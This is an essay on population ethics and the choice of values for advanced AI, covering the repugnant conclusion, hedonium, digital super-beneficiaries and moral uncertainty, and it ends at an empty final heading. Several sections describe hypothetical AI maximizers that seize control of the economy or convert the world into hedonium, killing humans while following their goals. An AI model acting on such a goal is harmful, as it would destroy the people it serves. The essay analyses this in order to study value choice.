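# The repugnant conclusion and the choice of values for advanced AI

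## The repugnant conclusion and a machine told to maximize total welfare

An AI system powerful enough to reshape the world, with a goal as broad as making the world better, needs a standard for what counts as better. Part of that standard is whether ten billion very happy people make a better world than a much larger number of people who are each far less happy. Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, studies such comparisons. Its best-known result is the repugnant conclusion, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Parfit showed that if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it, then for any population of excellent lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

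For decades this was mainly a problem for theorists. A philosopher who believes in adding up welfare can find the conclusion awkward and carry on much as before, since nobody can create the larger population. But a machine that maximizes a score searches for the option with the highest number, which often lies in extreme cases where a theory that works well for everyday choices may go badly wrong. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) compares the repugnant conclusion to "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a related point in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using equations to describe an AI that has taken control of the economy and maximizes one of several textbook formulas for social welfare. The formulas lead to very different worlds once the AI can redistribute consumption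 freely and control the size of the population, so even an AI whose goals match ours in principle could bring about bad outcomes for many people.

### Four ways to rank populations

Welfare here means how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero. A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many exist. Hilary Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main candidates.

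On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, or N × Q for N people with average welfare Q. On the average view, the value is just Q. On the critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed threshold α, so the value is N × (Q − α). The total view is the special case where α is zero. On person-affecting views, what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist anyway, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement.

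The repugnant conclusion follows from the total view by multiplication. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of one trillion. Ten trillion people at welfare 0.1 have the same total, and any larger population at that level exceeds it. Jeff Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, reaches the same conclusion in small steps. He compares a million people who have a million units of pleasure each with two million people who have 999,999 units each. Many people would choose the second group, which is twice as large and almost exactly as happy. Each further step doubles the population and takes one more unit from each person. The total nearly doubles each time until the last few steps, and it never falls. When everyone has a single unit of pleasure left, the total is vastly larger than it was at the start.

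Rejecting the total view does not dispose of the problem, because Parfit had a second argument that never mentions totals. As an illustration, take 1,000 people at welfare 100. Add 1,000 more people at welfare 80, without affecting the first group. It is hard to see how this makes things worse, since the newcomers have good lives and nobody has lost anything. Then level everyone to 91. Total welfare has gone up, average welfare has gone up and the inequality is gone, so this looks like an improvement. But now 2,000 people at 91 are better than 1,000 people at 100, and nothing stops us from repeating the procedure until the lives are barely worth living. (Impossibility theorems make the difficulty general.)

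Defenders of the total view reply that our reaction is mistaken. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, lists their reasons. People are bad at grasping very large numbers. They may picture themselves among the lucky few in the happy world. They also take "barely worth living" to describe a bad life, when by definition it is a life that the person living it has reason to be glad of. The last reason seems the strongest, because some of the standard examples do sound like lives nobody would want. Still, showing that an intuition is unreliable gives no positive reason to think that value adds up without limit.

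The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has a different problem. If there are 1,000 people at welfare 100 and the only choice is whom to add, adding one person at −50, a life of serious suffering, lowers the average to 99.85. Adding a hundred people at +50, all with lives well worth living, lowers it to 95.45. The average view therefore ranks adding the one miserable life above adding the hundred good ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Critical-level views with a positive threshold have a version of this problem too, because they count a life that is good but below the threshold as a loss, and enough small losses outweigh a few terrible lives.

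According to Growiec and Prettner, an AI maximizing average utility would favour a small population and could achieve one by means ranging from birth control to "outright killing". That result depends on whom the average covers. Growiec and Prettner average over the people alive at each moment, so a death takes a person out of the calculation. Greaves defines average utility over everyone who ever lives, so killing someone does not remove them from the average and usually worsens a life that still counts in it. A programmer who wrote "maximize average welfare" without specifying whom the average covers would leave open whether the machine could raise its score by killing people.

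### What a machine with a budget would build

Parfit's comparison allows the second population to be as large as it needs to be, but a machine has limited matter, energy and time. What it builds under the total view depends on how much welfare it can produce with those resources, and that may not be a vast population with dreary lives. If a dreary life takes nearly as many resources to support as an excellent one, the machine can produce more welfare by supporting excellent lives. *Population Ethics* makes the same point about human policy, saying that how best to promote total well-being is an empirical question and that simply adding people is unlikely to be the best way.

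An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the resources each mind requires. Suppose the machine starts with an empty world and 1,000 units of resources, and a mind with welfare w requires 0.0001 + w² units. The first term is a small fixed amount that every mind needs, and the second quadruples when welfare doubles. If every mind has welfare 1, the machine can create about 1,000 of them, for a total welfare of about 1,000. But the ratio of welfare to resources, w / (0.0001 + w²), is highest at w = 0.01. Each mind then requires 0.0002 units, so the machine can create five million of them, for a total of 50,000. Without the fixed amount, no welfare level would be best, because creating more minds with lower welfare would always raise the total.

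Now suppose a mind with welfare w costs the square root of w. Doubling the money spent on one mind quadruples its welfare, so the machine should never split its budget. One mind would have a welfare of 1,000,000, while two minds at half the price each would have 500,000 between them, and a thousand minds at welfare 1 would have 1,000.

These cost rules match two hypotheses in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), a paper on the moral claims of conscious software. Minds could range in scale from something like an insect to a superintelligence with more computing power than all of humanity. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds; if it grows faster, from a few enormous ones. Human-sized minds would produce the most welfare for their cost only if the relationship between the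 two had a threshold or kink near human scale. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, though perhaps less so if the concept of well-being is anchored in human experience. Even then, human brain structure would be wasteful, since much of the cortex processes high-resolution vision and blind people seem to be no less aware than anyone else.

Sebo reaches the same two possibilities from a utilitarian starting point, and expects the best future population to have either many more, much smaller beings or far fewer, much larger ones. Nobody knows which is true, but the first may already apply to animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, which they call a not unreasonable scientific view, insects together have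 the capacity of ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population.

A different axiology would change the result a great deal in the first example but not in the second. In the first, with a critical level of 0.5, minds at welfare 0.01 count as losses, and the best use of the budget is roughly 1,000 minds at welfare 1. A machine maximizing average welfare would spend its whole budget on a single mind at about 31.6. In the second example, the same giant mind is best on all three views. A critical level therefore guards against swarms of minimal minds but doesn't stop one mind from absorbing everything.

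Unlike the people in Parfit's version, the tiny minds in such a swarm need not lead drab lives. A being can have little welfare because it is small and short-lived, and still be in bliss for as long as it exists. Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* imagines "yayflies", gnats engineered to feel a few hours of overwhelming joy and then die. In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) supposes that there is only a 0.1% chance that yayflies feel anything, that each would have a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime, and that a hundred million could hatch every day with the resources needed to sustain one person. Over a human life of 100,000 days, they would produce an expected 10,000 human lifetimes' worth of pleasure. (Schwitzgebel's post gives a thousand, an arithmetical error that doesn't affect the argument.) Schwitzgebel takes the result as a reason to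 doubt classical utilitarianism. Sebo, who coined the phrase "rebugnant conclusion" for cases like this, thinks that utilitarians should accept it in theory.

### Hedonium

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book on the risks of machines much more capable than people, gives the best-known example of a machine taking this reasoning to its end. It describes an AI whose final goal is pleasure. Such an AI would try to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. To do so, it might first build general-purpose computing hardware, then run euphoric digital minds on it.

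Bostrom argues that a machine that maximizes pleasure has a reason to make those minds as efficient as possible, because each saving frees resources for more pleasure. The AI leaves out every faculty that pleasure does not require, which might mean memory, perception, language and the ability to plan, until little more than reward circuitry remains. It simulates that circuitry coarsely, skipping the lower-level workings of neurons. It stores the results of frequently repeated computations and looks them up. Several minds might share most of their machinery.

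A human brain does badly by this standard. It spends most of its effort on seeing, moving, remembering and keeping a body alive, and its capacity for pleasure evolved only as far as it helped reproduction. So the AI has no reason to run human minds, and it has a use for the matter and energy that keep human bodies going. Later in the book Bostrom considers an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right, in a universe where the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. There too, "a likely consequence is that we all die". In both cases the AI follows its instructions correctly and without hostility, and in the second it is also right about morality.

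The word "hedonium" predates the book. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* traces it to Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, in which he also used "dolorium" for matter optimized to produce pain. "Utilitronium" is a broader term that covers whatever a theory treats as valuable, such as satisfied preferences. Shulman asked how much pleasure and how much pain ideal hardware could produce per joule, and expected the two amounts to be equal.

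In a reply, Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning. Nobody can say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without first defining a unit of each, and Knutsson thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposal in the academic literature defines the unit as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. But hardware that maximized such differences might seem to reach an enormous count without feeling anything very wonderful. This is a serious difficulty for the scenario as a plan, whether or not hedonism is true, because a machine maximizes whatever its definition of pleasure picks out. If the definition is slightly off, the universe might end up full of something that has no value even to a hedonist.

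Even if the definition is right, pleasure is not the same as a happy life, and *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay addressed to people who hope for vast numbers of happy digital people, shows how far the two could diverge. At present only creatures with lives feel pleasure, but software could separate pleasure from lives. A loop of the moment just before someone proposes marriage and the moment of hearing "yes" would probably produce joy with less computing power than simulating the whole relationship. Company also takes computing power, since each simulated person has to keep a model of all the others, so the most efficient arrangement might be a great many solitary minds that never meet anyone. Pleasure might turn out to require consciousness, and consciousness might require memory, plans and a sense of time, in which case hedonium would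 look more like a population of people. But anyone who is relieved to hear this evidently cared about the lives all along and was treating pleasure as a stand-in for them.

Defenders of hedonium question whether we should trust our distaste for it. Sebo argues that self-interest, bias towards our own species, attachment to the status quo and insensitivity to scale would make conclusions of this kind feel wrong to us even if they were correct. A defender can add that people misjudge what they want. Variety usually brings pleasure because sameness bores us, so when we imagine an unvarying existence, we imagine the boredom too. But hedonium contains no boredom, and each of its moments is, by stipulation, better to live through than any we have known. Once we hold that fixed, the defender says, we have no remaining grounds for objecting.

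The best answer uses a case where boredom cannot be the explanation. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes two futures with equally many people. In one, they live rich lives of many different kinds. In the other, they all live exact copies of one excellent life, chosen by a designer who worked out which life scores highest. Most people prefer the first future, though the second has at least as much welfare. Nobody in the second future experiences the repetition, because each person lives only one life, so the preference for variety is not a confused worry about how sameness feels. The defender has to dismiss it as a spectator's taste with no moral weight, but that assumes the point in dispute, that the value of a world is the sum of how its moments feel. The argument from bias also applies to the defender's own view, because our conviction that pleasure is good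 comes from the same evolved minds as our conviction that a universe of looped pleasure would be a poor one.

*Eigenism* (2026) addresses the concern about redundancy by discounting new lives according to how much they overlap with existing ones. When M barely happy strangers with little distinctive history join a community of N people, their combined contribution depends on the fraction M / (N + M), which never exceeds 1 however large M becomes. A rule like that would remove most of the reward for filling the universe with copies. But a maximizer would then exploit the rule by looking for the differences that take the fewest resources to create and still make one life count as distinct from the next.

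Bostrom does not favour the all-hedonium outcome, and suggests keeping a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected to this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). The preserve would change only what happens in this galaxy, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. On a hedonist's ranking, that would be a far greater wrong than any ever committed on Earth. Häggström nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. His later paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the decision as a dilemma between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. The dilemma arises only while people can still choose the machine's values, because an AI already built to maximize total pleasure would convert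 the Milky Way too.

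## Digital minds that benefit more than humans do

Even if nobody builds a machine that maximizes pleasure, people could still end up competing with software for resources. If conscious digital minds exist one day, governments and citizens will have to decide how much of the world's wealth to give them, and they may have very strong claims to it.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any sacrifice than everyone else loses by it. Utilitarianism seems to tell us to sacrifice ourselves to the monster, which Nozick thought was an embarrassment for the theory. Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but pointed out that a huge population raises the same problem and is easy to imagine. In a 2021 chapter of the book *Rethinking Moral Status*, Shulman and Bostrom argue that software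 could make both the monster and the huge population real.

Shulman and Bostrom replace Nozick's term "utility monster", which they consider potentially offensive, with two others. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, so it would get more relief than you from the same painkiller. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its headache would matter more than an equally bad one of yours. Some philosophers think that nothing could have a higher moral status than a human being, so Shulman and Bostrom rest their case mainly on super-beneficiaries. That case requires only that digital minds could have at least the moral status we have.

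### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

What makes a life go well determines how digital minds could benefit more than humans do. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter. Preference theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us in a way that doesn't depend wholly on our attitudes to them.

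| Path | What digital minds could have | Theory of well-being it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Fast, exact copying | Any that allows digital minds welfare |
| Cost of living | Cheaper upkeep at the same standard of living | Any that allows digital minds welfare |
| Subjective speed | More experienced time per calendar year | Any on which experienced time is what counts |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasant states | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure |
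| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than any human's | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants that are easy to satisfy | Preference theory |
| Preference strength | Wants stronger than any human's | Preference theory, plus a way to compare strength across minds |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, virtue or achievement | Objective-list or flourishing theory |
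| Mind scale | A size that yields more welfare for its cost | Any, depending on how welfare grows with size |

Copying would let a digital population grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population grows in centuries. It would also make minds easy to replace. An owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware, so economic pressure could produce vast numbers of mature minds that live briefly when they could have lived for a very long time. Anyone who thinks dying young is a great deprivation has reason to think these minds have a strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

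Digital minds might also be cheap to support, since they need no food, housing or transport. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, notes that they offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to support, beyond the falling price of hardware.

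Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. One mind at a thousand times normal speed would therefore need about as much hardware as a thousand minds at normal speed, and the total view gives no reason to prefer either. People who care only about those who already exist do have a reason to prefer the faster mind, because a speed-up can benefit a mind that already exists.

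The easiest way to build a digital mind that benefits more than humans do is to give it preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Its only wish could be that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a certain red button once. On a simple preference theory, its life goes perfectly once that wish is satisfied, and on some accounts of preference it need not even be conscious. Many preference theorists would exclude such wishes as unreasonable, or count only those that a mind endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could meet these conditions too, for instance by giving a mind ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and company, and satisfying them in virtual reality.

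### One being's claim and the claims of many

Mathers's main objection is that the paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that converts resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, yet the first path they describe is that digital minds could be very numerous. A trillion minds may have more total welfare than ten billion people even if they are no more efficient than humans, individually or collectively.

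The objection is correct, and it affects the paper's substance as well as its wording. Someone who refuses to add up the claims of separate individuals can reject the combined claim of a trillion minds but may still have to give way to a single being with an enormous amount at stake. The remedies also differ, since limits on copying would prevent the trillion minds but not the single being. However, much of the paper's political argument requires only a large number of minds.

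Experts also expect large numbers of digital minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital-minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long after that all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of human populations of various sizes. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally. The median answers were one year for 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. On those figures, digital minds would overtake today's human population in welfare capacity between five and ten years after the first one appeared.

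Participants disagreed a great deal, which these medians don't show. The mean for a billion humans was 89 years, even excluding participants who answered "never". The median participant gave only a 40% chance that any digital mind would exist by 2040, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. They also asked what share of digital welfare, ten years on, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times human capacity. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

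*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses projections of the supply of AI chips and the demand for personable AI to estimate that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050. This is a slower rise, and the range spans several orders of magnitude. The paper also uses a different definition, counting systems with visible traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they feel anything.

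### Whether to create them

Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of whether we should create super-beneficiaries from how we should treat them once they exist. On the total view, failing to create them would be a catastrophe because the future would lose most of its potential value.

Strict person-affecting views imply that we have no duty to create digital minds, however happy they would be, and that we have a duty not to create them if their arrival would harm people who already exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar similarly argues that we have reason not to create "posthumans", because once they existed, they would have the stronger claim to our resources.

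Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict view also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Climate policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people who would live in a hotter world can't complain that we made them worse off. Mathers thinks this objection refutes fewer views than it seems to, because a person can believe that creating happy people is neutral without believing that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. They could think that whoever lives next century should live well and still see no reason to make that century's population larger.

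Weaker person-affecting views give existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. They leave some reason to create super-beneficiaries, which could outweigh the interests of existing people if enough welfare were at stake. Asymmetric views give us strong reasons not to create minds whose lives would be worse than nothing, even if avoiding this requires great sacrifices from us, but no matching reason to create happy ones. Some versions add a duty to keep the future's total welfare above zero. If some miserable lives are unavoidable, that duty could require us to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset them.

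### Living with them

Person-affecting views discount the welfare of people who only might exist, so they no longer protect us once super-beneficiaries exist. The welfare of these beings then counts in the same way as ours. A simple utilitarian would conclude that we should give them everything and let humanity die out, unless we were still useful to them.

Many moral theories reject this. They treat giving away all we own as generous but optional, and taking other people's property as wrong. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that even without utilitarianism, serious conflicts arise from three widely accepted principles: equal treatment in state benefits, equal votes and the freedom to have children.

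Suppose a state's basic income budget exactly covers subsistence for ten billion people, and then a trillion digital minds become eligible. Splitting that budget equally gives each recipient about 1% of what a human needs to survive. If a digital mind needs 1/120 as much as a human, the equal share is slightly more than enough to support every digital mind, but the humans starve.

Mathers replies that equal treatment does not mean equal payments. Disabled people often receive benefits that others do not, and few people call this unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. But meeting everyone's needs in this example would cost about 1.8 times the available budget, so someone must go without, and the money that supports one human could keep 120 digital minds alive. A richer state could cover the shortfall, but minds that copy themselves freely would soon create another.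 Mathers's solution therefore works only with a limit on copying, and the same limit applied to people would restrict their freedom to have children.

Voting raises the same problem. With one vote each, the digital minds in this example would outvote humans by a hundred to one and could rewrite the tax system and property law.

A theory that ignores how much anyone enjoys anything does not avoid these difficulties. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which a person is anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could in principle meet this standard without feeling anything. For Rawls, the strength of a citizen's desires does not add to the weight of their claims, so a utility monster would get no special share. But if there were a trillion artificial persons, each would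 still count as a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans, because the two differ too much in what makes them the same individual over time and in what keeps them in existence. They call for a new political philosophy to work out what each would owe the other.

We could favor humans, as states favor their own citizens when they spend more on them than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups. And if the justification is that we owe more to members of our own community, we may owe more to the AI systems we work with every day than to strangers on the other side of the world.

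### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom's own proposal is a compromise. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B, because the super-beneficiaries' welfare grows roughly in proportion to what they receive. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C may be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because an economy of digital minds could be so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed everything we have now. If the alternative is a struggle with even odds of ending in A or B, each side can expect only about half of what it wants, while C gives both sides nearly all of it. Shulman and Bostrom add that C is a hedge against moral error.

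The 90% figure is the weak point. Mathers notes that they never spell out the reasoning, and supposes that it rests on diminishing returns, since more wealth hardly helps people who are already very rich. Diminishing returns alone may not justify a figure that high. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth above subsistence adds the same amount to human welfare. Cutting our share to a ten-thousandth then removes four of those steps. If A would make us 10²⁰ times richer than subsistence, C gives us 16 steps out of 20, or 80%. To reach 90%, A would have to make us 10⁴⁰ times richer. The estimate is much safer if human welfare has a ceiling that great wealth would let us approach. But Mathers points out that Bostrom once suggested that advanced technology might provide new, expensive ways to make human lives better.

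The other figure is open to an objection that Häggström raised against a forerunner of C, the Milky Way preserve in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defended the preserve by arguing that the rest of the universe would still provide a nearly-as-great good "in fractional terms". In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström compared this to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Likewise, if the universe could support 10⁴⁰ super-beneficiaries, reserving 0.01% for humans under C means that 10³⁶ of them never live. A convinced utilitarian therefore has good reason to accept C when refusing might lead to A, but no reason to offer it once B is certain.

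### Keeping the bargain

For the same reason, C is hard to maintain. Humans would depend on an agreement with beings who outnumber them, think faster and could make better use of the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" judges whether safeguards are fair by considering whether we would accept the same rules among humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably require parents to show that they could support their children, or set quotas. If people could duplicate themselves, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Similar rules could apply to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

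Designing minds to agree is more troubling. Most of us accept that parents teach their children respect for older generations, but many would object to parents who engineered it into an embryo's genes. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the engineered child and a digital mind. A child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some set of preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the implanted respect, while a digital mind could perhaps have no such conflict. These differences answer the worry that the mind would be unhappy or divided, but they do little to show that its agreement justifies the arrangement, since the same methods could produce minds that gladly agreed to starve.

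Designing such a mind could also harm it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company building Emma, a digital emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking resembles a dream or a psychosis, and about another million before it becomes coherent. She may well have emotions and conscious thoughts for much of the second period. She could not have agreed to go through this, whatever she agrees to afterwards. Bradley and Saad think we should delay creating minds like Emma until we have resolved such problems, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

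### Theories that would keep humans

The philosopher Frank Hong asked in 2024 whether a theory that values only welfare could give us any reason to keep humanity. Suppose that the resources supporting one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times that human's welfare. Replacing the human raises both total and average welfare. The replacement is also an improvement under critical-level views, unless the threshold is extremely high, and under prioritarian views, which give more weight to benefits for the worse off. Repeating the step eventually leaves no humans. Under strong person-affecting views, the replacement is not an improvement, because nobody is better off. In Hong's version of these views, it is not worse either, because worlds with different inhabitants are incomparable.

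Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, applies the concern for the worse off to groups. It adds up the welfare within each group, passes each total through a curve that flattens as the total rises, and then adds the results. If the curve is a square root and super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient as humans, the best share for humans is 1 / (k + 1). That is about 0.1% when k is 1,000 and about 0.01%, the share in policy C, when k is 10,000. With a logarithmic curve, humans get half whatever k is, and the theory doesn't determine which curve is right.

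The theory also needs a rule about what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism and favours replacing us. Hong suggests treating individuals as a group when their membership explains large differences in welfare, and testing the results against our judgments about fair distribution. To stop people from creating value by dividing a population, Hong also treats worlds with different groups as incomparable. A serious drawback is that a world in which oppression has made bald men a new group would be no worse than one in which they had been left alone.

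Dan Hendrycks gives up impartiality instead. In *Eigenism*, an agent or a community weights each being's welfare by its connectedness and adds the results. A being's connectedness is how much of the agent's or community's own pattern of memories, relationships and values it carries. The theory's discount for overlapping lives comes from this weighting, because beings that carry the same information split the weight given to it. On this view, a mayor should not sell Chicago's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster with no ties to the city. But strangers and people in the far future also count for less, and deleting 999 of a thousand identical minds is like closing browser tabs, even if all of them were happy.

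The theory protects us better against crowds of barely happy minds than against super-beneficiaries. Suppose that a tenth of a community's pattern is generic, such as a shared language, and that a million people with welfare 100 carry the whole pattern. The community's score is 100. If a billion strangers with welfare 1 arrive and carry only the generic part, they receive nearly all the credit for that part and the score falls to about 90. If the strangers have welfare 100,000, the score instead rises to about 10,080. Under the theory, giving them the humans' resources would then be an improvement even if it killed every human and made the strangers only 1% happier. Hendrycks also describes a variant that passes welfare through a flattening curve. A logarithmic curve would protect the humans in this example, but their survival would then depend on the choice of curve, as it does in Hong's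 theory.

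## Acting while unsure which population theory is true

Every population axiology described so far has an implication that most people reject. Impossibility theorems prove that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle on a list of plausible ones, so there is little hope of finding a better theory. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, conclude that an honest inquirer has to be unsure which theory is true. Yet people and governments make choices that affect who will exist, and an AI system might have to as well, so they need a way to decide despite this uncertainty.

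Someone unsure which population theory is true could follow the one they find most credible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a person who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, but splits that 90% evenly among ten versions and gives the remaining 10% to egoism. Egoism is then the most credible single theory, at 10% against 9% for each version of utilitarianism, so the person may do something they are 90% sure is wrong. Anyone following this rule also ignores how much is at stake.

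### Expected moral value

The most popular alternative treats doubt about morality like doubt about the weather. We calculate an option's expected moral value by multiplying its value on each theory by our credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, then adding the results. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) defends a general form of this rule as the default. Greaves and Ord point out that people lock their bicycles even when the chance of theft on a given day is below 5%, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing a bicycle. Similarly, it can be reasonable to act on a theory we doubt if much more is at stake on that theory than on the others.

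Applying the rule requires a common scale, which moral theories do not provide. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare 50 with sixteen people at welfare 25. The smaller population is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. If we give each theory half our credence and treat their units as equal, the larger population's expected value is higher by 87.5. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million would not change how it ranks any two populations, and the smaller population's expected value would then be higher by about 12.5 million.

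Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, in which case we cannot apply the rule. Others use a content-based method, which looks for something the theories agree on. For example, the total view and a person-affecting view give the same reason for helping someone who already exists, so we can set the value of that help equal on both and let them differ only about people who might exist later. Structural methods instead equalize the spread of each theory's values, for instance by assigning one score to every theory's best option and another to every theory's worst. This gives the theories more equal influence, but the result can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose.

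### The advantage of the total view

Weighing population theories by expected moral value heavily favours the total view. Adding one person at welfare 50 to a world of 1,000 people at welfare 100 raises the total by 50 and lowers the average by about 0.05. In a world of a million such people, the total still rises by 50 but the average falls by only about 0.00005. Greaves and Ord show that, for any fixed exchange rate between the total and average views and any nonzero credence in the total view, adding the person has the higher expected moral value once the population is large enough. Many people have the opposite intuition, that an extra below-average life does more good in a nearly empty world than in a crowded one.

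The imbalance is greater in choices that affect human extinction or space settlement. On the total view, the stakes grow without limit as the number of possible future people grows. On a person-affecting view, they cannot exceed what present people could gain or lose, and on the average view they are also bounded.

Greaves and Ord work through an example using the content-based method. In it, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people every century, which makes 70 trillion future lives. The present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each person gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The reduction adds 700 million lives in expectation, and the sacrifice loses welfare equivalent to seven million lives. On the total view, the sacrifice is better by the equivalent of 693 million lives, while on the person-affecting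 view it is worse by seven million. The first figure is 99 times the second, so the sacrifice has the higher expected moral value if our credence in the total view is more than about 1% of our credence in the person-affecting view.

In their space example, present people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century, and humanity eventually settles 100,000 planets. Each settlement has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and lasts 200,000 years. The ratio is a hundred million to one. Even ten settlements lasting a thousand years each would give a ratio of about 49 to one. Structural methods make such results harder to get, though the total view can still prevail under some of them, but only in more complicated circumstances.

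Forecasts about the next million years are unreliable, so one response is to give the total view less weight in choices that depend on them. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) develops such a method for AI systems, in which a theory's weight can vary from one action to another. But the method can select an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose option X is worth 10 on one theory and 2 on another, and option Y is worth 9 and 1. If doubts about X's effects lead us to weight the theories 10% and 90% for X but equally for Y, X scores 2.8 and Y scores 5. Szabo and Modgil see this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups, and they do not think it is necessarily a fault. It seems simpler to put the doubt into the forecast. If the long future has only a one in ten chance of happening, the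 ratio in the extinction example falls from 99 to 9, and no option loses to one that every theory ranks lower.

### A blended threshold

The theory that prevails in large populations is a critical-level view, which may or may not be the total view. Credence in several critical-level views works like credence in a single one whose threshold is their credence-weighted average. Someone with 40% credence in the total view, whose threshold is zero, and 10% in a view with threshold α should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with threshold α/5. Expected moral value then counts strongly against creating extra people whose lives would fall below that averaged threshold.

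This would change what the machine with 1,000 units of resources does. On the total view, it creates five million minds at welfare 0.01. If it had 80% credence in the total view and 20% in a critical level of 0.5, it would act on a threshold of 0.1 and do best to create about 25,000 minds at welfare 0.2.

Maximizing expected moral value still implies what Greaves and Ord call the effective weak repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, we should treat some population of lives barely above the blended threshold as better. If most of our credence in critical-level views is in the total view, the threshold is close to zero and those lives are barely worth living.

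### Insurance or mugging

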